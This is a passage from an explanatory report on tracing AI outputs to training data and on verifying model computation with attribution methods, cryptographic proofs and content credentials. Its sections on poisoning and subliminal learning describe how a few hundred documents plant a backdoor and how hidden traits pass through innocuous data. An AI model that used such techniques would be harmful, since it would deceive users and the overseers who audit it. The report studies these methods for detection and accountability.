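|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

If both documents are present, the formula predicts that removing one will lower the output by 0.5, when in fact the output stays the same. The provenance polynomial for this case, *d*₁ + *d*₂, would predict this correctly, but nobody can derive such a polynomial from a neural network's training run.

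Researchers now score attribution methods by how well they predict actual retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to remove, for example 1% of it each time.
2. Retrain the model without each subset and measure how the output changes.
3. Predict the same changes by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples.
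4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the predictions put the changes in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

Since only the order counts, the toy model's predictions would score a perfect 1.

MAGIC is the most accurate method, and it calculates the influence function exactly. Training consists of many small updates, each of which depends smoothly on the one before. MAGIC starts from the output and works backwards through every update, adding up each example's effect. It also fixes all the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, so that it predicts how this particular model would have turned out. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than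 guessing. The predictions get worse as more data are removed, because they rely on a straight-line approximation that is less accurate for larger changes.

For each output it explains, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share this computation among many outputs. Their method, SPELL, uses each backward pass to measure a weighted mixture of outputs, then estimates each output's attribution scores from these measurements. They tested it on 500 outputs from a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. Running MAGIC separately for every output took 500 passes and scored 0.995. SPELL scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. It beat the other low-compute methods, but at 0.39 its results are weak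 evidence about any single output.

These tests attribute outputs only to the fine-tuning data. Anything the model learned earlier, including any mistakes, is part of the fixed starting point. To run the tests, the developer needs the complete fine-tuning data and a training procedure that it can repeat exactly. The benefits office could meet these conditions for its 10,000 decisions, and a few fine-tuning runs might be acceptable to explain a disputed refusal. Applying the tests to a large model's original training would take several times as much compute as the whole training run.

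### Facts that appear many times

Large training sets repeat the same facts across documents, and Yu and colleagues tested how this affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. For a fact that appeared in *N* documents, a method's score was the share of those documents in its top *N* results. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC scored 0.70 and another approximation, TRAK, scored about 0.9. With 50 documents per fact, EK-FAC fell to 0.45 and TRAK to below 0.1. TRAK's score also fell to almost zero when the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

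Part of the trouble was that averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal from the few words that carry a fact. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient for each word contains the factor (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that word. If the model has learned the key word well enough to give it a probability of 0.99, this factor reduces the word's gradient to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised scores by 35 to 72 percentage points.

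Calculating influence more accurately doesn't settle which documents a method should identify. If 50 documents state a fact, a model trained with any one of them removed would probably still reproduce it, so each document's counterfactual effect is close to zero. The benchmark nevertheless scores a method on whether it finds all 50. That makes sense for someone who wants to correct the fact everywhere, but it is closer to testing whether a method finds the documents that contain the fact than whether it finds the ones that made a difference.

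### Matching, supporting and tagging

Other tools address the easier question of whether an answer's wording appears in the training data, rather than the counterfactual one. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long, unusual strings of words that appear word for word in both a model's answer and its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches several trillion tokens within seconds, but works only for models whose training data are open to search. Its developers warn users not to interpret a matching document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages, and the search misses any source the model paraphrased.

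In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) test methods for finding documents that support an answer but word it differently. They wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models on them and asked the models about their contents. They also made decoy articles that kept the topic and much of the wording but lacked the facts needed for the answers. A method succeeded if its top ten results included a supporting document. The best ordinary search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time on average, while a ranker trained for the task succeeded 52.2% of the time. The ranker's success rate was 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones.

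The models had also trained on paraphrases of each article, and the benchmark accepts any of these, so a success doesn't show which version the model learned from. Li and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't definitively establish causation. They offer the tool as an aid for human auditors, not as an automatic way to assign legal or causal responsibility.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the record of an answer's source into the model. Developers give every dataset a tag. They train the model on each example twice, once in its normal form and once with a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer who then adds the marker to a question gets a tag along with the answer. Across five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A small separate classifier trained to recognise the datasets was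 right about 98% of the time, but this kind of external matching became inaccurate when answers were a single letter, while DebugLM's tags remained accurate.

But even when a tag is correct, the model might well have given the same answer without training on that dataset. One of the five datasets was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. One model answered 77% of the WMDP test questions correctly before this training and 78% afterwards. It tagged all its test answers "WMDP", although it had evidently known most of them already. The tag indicates which dataset a question and answer resemble, but not whether the model needed that dataset to answer. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

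| Method | What a result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The training data contain the same words | Whether the model learned them from that document |
| DataDignity | A document probably backs the answer | Whether the document influenced it |
| DebugLM | The answer fits what the model associates with a dataset | Whether the answer would differ without that dataset |
| Influence scores and datamodels | Removing an example would probably change the output | Whether the example is true |

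### Checking someone else's scores

Accurate attribution takes so much computing power that outsiders will usually have to rely on the developer's scores, and the developer may have an interest in the result. Karchmer and colleagues consider a company that pays people according to how much their data influenced a model. The company could halve its payments by calculating the correct scores and then dividing them all by two.

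An auditor could retrain the model on some random subsets and measure how well the scores predict the results, but this isn't enough. Suppose the average squared error is 0.22. The auditor can't tell whether this is the best that any linear formula could do or whether honest scores would have achieved 0.022. The protocol therefore estimates the lowest achievable error as well, which is possible without finding the formula that achieves it:

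1. The auditor sends the company a list of random subsets of the training data and the random seeds to use. The auditor secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The company trains a model on every subset and returns the models together with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor repeats the training for the marked subsets and stops if any model differs from the company's.
4. The auditor uses the models to estimate the error of the company's scores and the lowest error that any linear formula could achieve. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance *ε*, the auditor rejects the scores.

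The number of times the auditor must retrain grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², so halving the tolerance *ε* quadruples that number. The number does not depend on how many training examples there are, although each retraining takes longer on a larger dataset. If a dishonest company's scores are outside the tolerance, it will fail the check with high probability, however much computing power it has.

That tolerance may matter to individual contributors. If each subset contains a random half of the data, the gap is the sum of the squared differences between the company's scores and the best ones, so a tolerance of 0.01 would let the company lower one person's score by 0.1.

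The guarantee is also relative to the best linear formula, which may be poor. In the example of the two interchangeable documents, the best formula has an average squared error of 1/16, and scores based on it would pass the check even though they wrongly predict that removing one document weakens the output. The auditor and the company must also agree on the training set at the start. The check does not show that the company used that set to train the model it sells. Proofs about training runs try to establish that.

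### When the training data are wrong

Suppose attribution works perfectly. For the claimant with the train fares, it could identify the past decisions that pushed the model towards refusing her. Some would be among the 200 mistaken ones, but correct refusals might rank just as highly, since the model also learned to refuse from them. Someone who knows the rule on expenses would have to read the decisions to tell them apart. Once they had found a few mistakes, they could use a lineage record of each decision's caseworker and date to find the rest. Both tools help in this case because a reader who knows what to look for can see the mistakes, and the claimant has a reason to complain.

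Deliberate sabotage is harder to find. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but compromising it took no more poisoned documents. Its training data contained roughly one poisoned document for every billion tokens.

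A lineage record would list those 250 documents accurately, with their addresses and dates, among a vast number of harmless ones. The record would become useful once somebody suspected a particular website or author. Someone reading a random sample would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents, and an automatic filter would need some idea of what the poison looks like. Attribution needs a bad output to start from, and a backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger. Even then, current methods might find only some of the documents. If EK-FAC found 45% of them, as it did for facts taught by 50 documents, about 137 would remain, and the developer couldn't assume that these were too few to matter.

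Sometimes a reader can find nothing in the training data that explains an output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models hadn't started from the same or a closely matched base model.

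Inspecting the content fails here by design, because each example is an unremarkable list of numbers. Attribution might do a little better. A developer who had noticed the preference for owls could estimate how that preference would change without the number data, and might correctly blame the dataset. But the highest-ranked examples would still be lists of numbers, so the developer could not confirm the result by reading them. Lineage is the most useful tool in this case because a record that names the teacher gives the developer a model to test, but it helps only if someone thinks to test for that trait.

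The two experiments therefore support different safeguards. A complete list of sources does little against poisoning until someone has reason to distrust one of them. With subliminal learning, knowing the source may be the only practical warning, and that requires a record of which model wrote the data.

### Gaps in the record

Such records are often incomplete. For *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They reported that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences the sites did give were wrong.

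A later audit by the group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. Someone who checks only a dataset's own licence would miss most of these restrictions. Licences are among the easier things to record, since they are usually written down somewhere. If they are lost as datasets pass from one developer to the next, less formal facts, such as which model wrote a batch of examples, are unlikely to be preserved.

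Without a record, an investigator can try to infer a model's history from its behaviour. Developers often train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which is called distillation, and some companies forbid others to distil their models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies the teacher from the student's grammar. Its method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five of these. For example, one model often writes phrases like "let me try", while another often uses numbered headings. SCOUT discards patterns that all the candidate teachers share, then checks whether the student resembles one candidate more than expected, given how similar the candidates are to each other.

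The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models. Each descended from a model that had learned from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and other groups had since trained it further. SCOUT traced all 12 to DeepSeek-R1 using only their current answers. In a separate test on 19 student models, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, and SCOUT never named a wrong one.

The evidence does not survive every kind of further training. Jang and colleagues took 18 students of one teacher and fine-tuned each on 1,000 answers from a second. They then removed the second teacher from the list, to see whether SCOUT could still recognise the first among the three that remained:

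| Share of the second round completed | First teacher identified |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 of 18 |
| 2% | 18 of 18 |
| 5% | 15 of 18 |
| 100% | 6 of 18 |

Guessing among three candidates would also give 6 of 18. A thousand answers were enough to hide the earlier teacher from this method, and a developer could exploit that. Jang and colleagues caution that another method might still find a trace, but they prove a limit for any auditor who sees only the outputs. If two training histories are equally likely beforehand, the auditor's chance of identifying the right one is at most (1 + *TV*)/2. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the outputs of the two models differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *TV* is 0.2, no such auditor can be right more than 60% of the time. Failure to detect a teacher therefore doesn't establish that the developer never used it. A log entry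 made at the time would have shown whether the developer did.

### Repairing a model

In a database, once someone knows that a row is false, deletion propagation shows which outputs depended on it. A trained model's parameters reflect all its training documents at once, so there is no separate entry for each document that a developer could delete.

Retraining without the bad data removes their influence, provided the developer has found all of them. For the benefits office, this means correcting the 200 decisions and repeating the fine-tuning, which is practical. For a large model, it may mean repeating months of work. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Machine Unlearning* to prepare for this by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions. With 20 equal parts, removing one document requires about a twentieth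 of the work. But 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would almost certainly affect all 20 parts, so the developer would have to retrain everything.

Other forms of unlearning adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the bad data. Datamodels can guide the adjustment, but Karchmer and colleagues note that one such attempt required training more than 10,000 models. Methods that need less computation may only hide the unwanted information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models after unlearning and again after rounding their parameters, a routine step to save memory. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal before the rounding and 83% after it.

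Attribution scores don't guarantee that a repair will work either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects on language models of removing training data or changing its weight. It also investigates rewriting the influential examples instead. That would suit the benefits office, since the 200 cases are genuine and only the decisions in them are wrong.

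DebugLM offers a quicker measure that needs no retraining. A developer can put a dataset's tag in front of a prompt, and the model will refuse to answer questions it associates with that dataset. In tests by Mo and colleagues, models refused nearly all targeted questions and almost no others. However, the method leaves the parameters unchanged and blocks good answers along with bad ones. If the office used it on the batch of past decisions that contained the mistakes, the model would stop deciding similar claims, and staff would have to decide them.

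Withdrawing the model is the surest way to prevent further errors, and it doesn't require anyone to know which examples were bad. But neither withdrawing nor retraining the model reverses the refusals it has already issued. To find those, the office needs a record of which version of the model decided each claim. If other agencies have trained their own models on its decisions, those models may repeat the mistake about travel expenses. A lineage record could identify them, and without one the agencies may not know they have anything to correct.

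## What does a cryptographic proof of a model's computation guarantee?

A record of which model version decided each claim helps only if it is accurate, and the supplier that runs the model usually writes that record. The supplier could move the benefits office to a cheaper model during busy weeks and still log the approved version. Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model on an input) let an outsider check what ran without relying on the supplier's log.

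Such a proof establishes a statement of this form:

There are weights *w* with commitment *c* such that *y* = M_w(*x*).

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and M_w is the model with weights *w*, the numbers it learned in training. The supplier is the prover and knows *w*. The client or an auditor is the verifier and needs only *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof.

The commitment *c* is a short value that the supplier calculates from the weights and publishes in advance. Because *c* is much shorter than the weights, many sets of weights must share each value, but nobody can feasibly find two that do. A useful proof therefore has to show that the prover holds suitable weights, not just that such weights exist. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this requirement knowledge soundness. Ordinary soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting the client to accept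 a false statement. Zero knowledge protects the supplier's trade secrets, since it means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

The statement needs more conditions to rule out every way of cheating, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds two. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a supplier that controlled the random numbers could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked. Sable derives the random numbers from the prompt, the commitment and a number that the client supplies. It also proves that the answer ended where the model's stopping rule requires. Otherwise the first half of any valid answer would also be valid, and a supplier could save money by cutting answers short.

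The commitment *c* also does not name the model, so somebody has to establish that it belongs to the one the benefits office approved. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing *c* from them. If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the supplier used the same weights it committed to earlier.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a multiplication that takes much less work than repeating it. Take these matrices, written row by row:

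- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], which the supplier says is A·B

The client picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares A·(B·*r*) with C·*r*. If C is correct, the two are always equal. For *r* = (1, 1), B·*r* is (11, 15), so A·(B·*r*) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93). C·*r* is (19 + 22, 43 + 50), which is also (41, 93).

Now suppose the supplier changes the 50 to 51. There are four possible vectors:

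| *r* | A·(B·*r*) | C·*r* with the false entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column by zero. A supplier who knew that the client would use (1, 0) could put anything in that column, so the client has to choose the vector at random after receiving C. At least half of the vectors catch any given error, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

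Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications, while one test takes 3*n*². For *n* = 5,120, the width of the model Qwen2.5-32B, the test takes 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion, or about 1,700 times fewer.

Freivalds's test still requires the client to have both matrices, and in a language model one of them is often part of *w*. Sable and many other systems use a relative of the test called sumcheck, which needs only a few values from each matrix. For example, the entry 50 in C is the sum 3·6 + 4·8. Number the two terms *k* = 0 and *k* = 1. The formula 3 + *k* gives the entries from A, and 6 + 2*k* gives the entries from B. The check then runs as follows:

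1. The supplier multiplies the formulas and sends *g*(*k*) = (3 + *k*)·(6 + 2*k*) = 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*².
2. The client checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The client picks a random value of *k*, such as 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 128.
4. The supplier gives the values of the two original formulas at *k* = 5, which are 8 and 16, and proves that they match its commitments. The client checks that 8·16 = 128.

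To claim 51, the supplier would have to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13*k* + 2*k*². This passes the second step, but at *k* = 5 it gives 133 instead of 128. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two points at most, so a *k* chosen at random from billions of values will almost certainly expose the false claim. Longer sums need more rounds, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that *n* rounds are enough for 2ⁿ terms, so 13 rounds cover 8,192. For steps that are hard to express as sums, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

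The client doesn't have to be online for this. The supplier can derive the "random" challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't know a challenge before it has fixed its answer. Anyone, including a tribunal's expert, can then check the proof months later.

These guarantees apply to the protocol, and a bug in the software can still undermine them. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (April 2026) described how the security firm exploited flaws in Google's proving code to produce a proof of a better result than Google's without making any scientific advance. Google has since fixed the code.

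### Which arithmetic?

The equation *y* = M_w(*x*) implies that the same model and input always give the same output, which isn't true of most AI systems. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word depends on that one.

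Sable removes the ambiguity by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice for the next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so the supplier has to serve that version to its customers. If it served the original, it would sometimes have no valid proof for an answer it had computed honestly.

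### Proving costs

Proofs make checking cheap at the prover's expense. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The systems of 2026 are far faster, as this table based on figures from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues shows:

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
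| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 | One H100 GPU |

Some of the improvement comes from newer hardware, and the systems prove different things. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the company's system, FlashProve, as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation needed. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but certifies only the token that follows it. Its speed is therefore measured by the amount of text processed rather than the amount certified. An optional setting checks every token of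 a reply against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Paying 6.4 cents for every reply from a popular chatbot would be expensive, but a benefits office might well pay that much for evidence about a decision that affects someone's income for months.

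Sable achieves its speed without zero knowledge, and Solberg calculates how quickly its proofs would expose a secret model's weights. Each proof reveals an encoded form of the weights at 153 random places out of 2²², or about 4.2 million. Half of the places are enough to reconstruct all the weights. A client who kept *T* proofs would expect to have seen a share of 1 − e^(−153*T*/2²²) of the places, which reaches one half at *T* ≈ 19,000. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes.

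### Trusted hardware and recomputation

Specialised chips can provide evidence of which program is running with much less computation. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A client who knows the right hash can tell whether the expected program is running. Rounding doesn't affect this check because the chip signs a hash of the program, not its numerical results.

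Attestation transfers the client's trust to the chip maker. Song points out that the client then relies on the maker's keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 protections. This exclusion matters because the company under suspicion may own the building where the chips are.

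Another option is for a checker with the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers to run the model again. This requires either identical arithmetic or some tolerance for rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses tolerance. The supplier sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, designed to change very little with small rounding differences, and the checker compares it with a fingerprint from its own run. Customers of a secret model can't do this themselves because they don't have the weights.

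Spot checks reduce the work further. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the supplier commit to all the intermediate values of a run. The supplier then reveals the values along selected paths through the network, and the client recomputes them. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took 12.4, whereas they measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The method has weaker soundness, and they recommend it for repeated audits backed by penalties.

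The chance of detection depends on how much of the computation is wrong. If a share *σ* of the parts is bad and the auditor checks *k* at random, the auditor finds at least one bad part with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. With 20 checks:

| Share of the computation that is bad | Chance of detection in one audit | Chance of detection in 30 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9999% | Practically certain |
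| 1% | 18% | 99.8% |
| One part in a million | 0.002% | 0.06% |

Spot checks are good at exposing a supplier that routinely runs a cheaper model, but may miss one that tampers with a single important value. Song's system combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so it can work with the ordinary rounding of commercial models. At its default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch suppliers that cut costs, and says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output. A benefits decision may depend on one word, so the office would need stricter settings or a proof of the whole answer.

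| | Cryptographic proof of the full run | Hardware attestation | Recomputation and spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client has to trust | The cryptography and the proof software | The chip maker and the physical security of the chips | A checker with access to the weights, or the luck of the sample |
| Cost | Roughly 40 to 95 times the inference | Little more than the inference | A second run, or a small fraction of one for spot checks |
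| Model size | Up to 401 billion parameters so far, with 16 billion active per token | Any model that the supported chips can run | Any model that the checker can run, or larger ones for spot checks |
| Rounding differences | Needs a version of the model with exact arithmetic | Irrelevant | Needs identical arithmetic or a tolerance |

The best method depends on who distrusts whom. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes methods for parties with little trust in each other. Its tentative first choice is to use facilities with no network connection to rerun random samples from records committed in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup if they mature enough to become the better option.

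### Proofs about training

A proof of inference starts from finished weights and does not show how the supplier obtained them. The audit of attribution scores in the previous section did not show this either. Proofs of training address this gap, though they differ a good deal in what they establish about the data.

The earlier schemes rely on samples and statistics. In proof-of-learning, a trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier replays some of the steps between them. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also describe research on checking whether a training set that the owner can't share must have contained certain records or kinds of data. They argue that such tests are much weaker if the trainer didn't commit to the data beforehand.

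Their own method starts with a commitment to the whole dataset. Each entry contains an example and a label with its source, its licence and the code that prepared it. The trainer also publishes a hash of a policy, which can include limits such as a maximum number of medical examples per pass through the data. For every update to the model, the trainer then proves three things:

- The batch of examples came from the committed dataset.
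- The update followed the declared training method, within a stated tolerance for approximations.
- The update started from the weights that the previous one produced.

A final proof combines all the updates and confirms that the trainer kept to the limits. It takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

Proving one update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. A single pass over the benefits office's 10,000 past decisions, in batches of 64, would require 157 updates. At that speed, proving them would take 44 to 82 minutes. Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by training only small additions to a frozen model, so the proof doesn't cover the data used to train the original model.

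This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used no outside examples. But it would verify the 200 decisions that miscounted travel expenses along with the other 9,800. The accuracy of the labels also depends on whoever wrote them. A proof that a model used only "permissively licensed" examples would carry over every licensing mistake like those Longpre and colleagues found.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, want to prove that a model learned from an approved dataset, using less computation than it would take to prove each training step. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of the dataset, which includes a commitment to its contents. The supplier fine-tunes a model and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. For each layer, it multiplies these differences by numbers derived from its commitments to the signed description, then adds the results to get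 a check value. With each response, the supplier proves that the signature is valid, that it calculated the differences and check values correctly, and that a hash links the description to the prompt and the response.

The steps that Namazi and colleagues prove don't support their conclusion that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data. Suppose a layer has two weights that went from (2, 5) to (3, 1), and the derived numbers are 7 and 2. The differences are (1, −4), and the check value is 1·7 − 4·2 = −1. All of this would still hold if the supplier had trained on a different dataset or picked the new weights at random. Likewise, a hash of a prompt and a response doesn't show that the model wrote the response. Under the formal soundness theorem, a proof is a forgery only if it relies on a description the authority never signed. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining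 ZKPROV with proofs of training and inference, which would fill these gaps but bring back the heavy computation they wanted to avoid.

A newer approach tests the finished model. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLMPoT certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

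| Scheme | What it certifies | What this establishes about the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Replaying some steps leads from one saved model to the next | The replayed steps are consistent with the data that the trainer handed over |
| Training-data checks | Statistical evidence that certain records were present | Some of its contents, with some probability |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Every update followed the declared method and policy | Every example used for fine-tuning came from the committed dataset |
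| ZKPROV | A valid signature, correct subtraction and a hash of the exchange | An authority signed its description |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on inputs that the auditor chose | Nothing about which examples the trainer used |

None of these schemes checks whether the examples are true.

### Signed data

Proofs of inference have the same gap. A proof for the refused benefits claim would verify that the model produced the refusal, but not that the £9,000 figure behind it was correct. Song lists the truth of external tools' outputs among the things the system doesn't cover, and a payroll lookup is such a tool.

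Defenders of proofs can reply that the guarantee needn't start at the model's input. The employer could sign each earnings record with a private key, which lets anyone with the matching public key check that the record came from that employer and hasn't changed since. The proof would then establish a longer statement:

There are weights *w* with commitment *c*, and a signature on the earnings record *e* that is valid under the employer's public key, such that *y* = M_w(*e*, *x*), where *x* is now the rest of the input.

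This is an improvement because the office couldn't invent an earnings figure, and nobody between the employer and the model could alter one unnoticed. If the £9,000 turned out to be wrong, the employer couldn't blame the tax authority's database.

But the clerk who typed the extra zero would have used the same payroll software, which would have signed the record. A signature certifies who stated the figure but doesn't show that it is true. The same limit applies to ZKPROV. Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority honestly authenticates genuine data, but an honest authority can still be mistaken.

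Signatures also don't show whether a record is still current. If the employer noticed the error and signed a correction, the signature on the first record would remain valid, and a system that used the old record could still produce a proof. To prevent this, the statement being proved would have to require the latest record, and somebody would have to maintain a list of current records.

A second signed source could help more. If the claimant's bank signed a statement showing that £900 arrived from the employer, the office would have two conflicting records and a reason to investigate. But a signed payslip from the same payroll software would probably repeat the £9,000.

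### What the supplier can no longer deny

Proofs of inference protect best against dishonesty about the computation. A supplier that ran a smaller model could produce a valid proof for the commitment *c* only by also running the committed model and getting the same answer, so it would save nothing. Adding a hidden instruction to the client's prompt would also make the check fail in Sable, because the proof would be for a different input. If the check passes, someone reviewing the refused claim can rule out this kind of dishonesty and only has to examine the data and the rule.

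A proof also prevents a supplier from later denying which version of its model produced an output. Suppose an investigation finds that one version counted travel expenses as earnings. If a refusal came with a proof for that version's commitment, the supplier couldn't claim that a different version had produced it.

Proofs work for this purpose only if every decision must come with one. Otherwise the supplier can choose which answers to prove. A valid proof points to the supplier, or to someone it gave the weights to, only if the weights are secret. If they are public, anyone with a suitable GPU could run the model on the claimant's details and prove the result, so the proof wouldn't show that the supplier had handled her case. Tying the refusal to a company requires that company's signature.

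## Do watermarks and signed labels tell the public who is answerable for content?

Companies can digitally sign photographs, videos and other files. The leading standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Darapaneni and colleagues trace to projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its signed metadata are called content credentials. AI companies also use watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself. Since August 2026, laws in the EU and California have required AI companies to mark much of what their systems produce.

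### How content credentials work

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera and the reader's software go through these steps:

1. The camera records assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short value that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed a single pixel.
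3. It combines the hash and references to the assertions in a record called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority states who holds the matching public key.
5. The reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list of authorities that it accepts.

C2PA calls the whole package a manifest, and one manifest can refer to others. If the newspaper crops the picture, its editing software can add a second manifest that refers to the camera's, so a reader can trace the cropped version back to the original photo of the flood.

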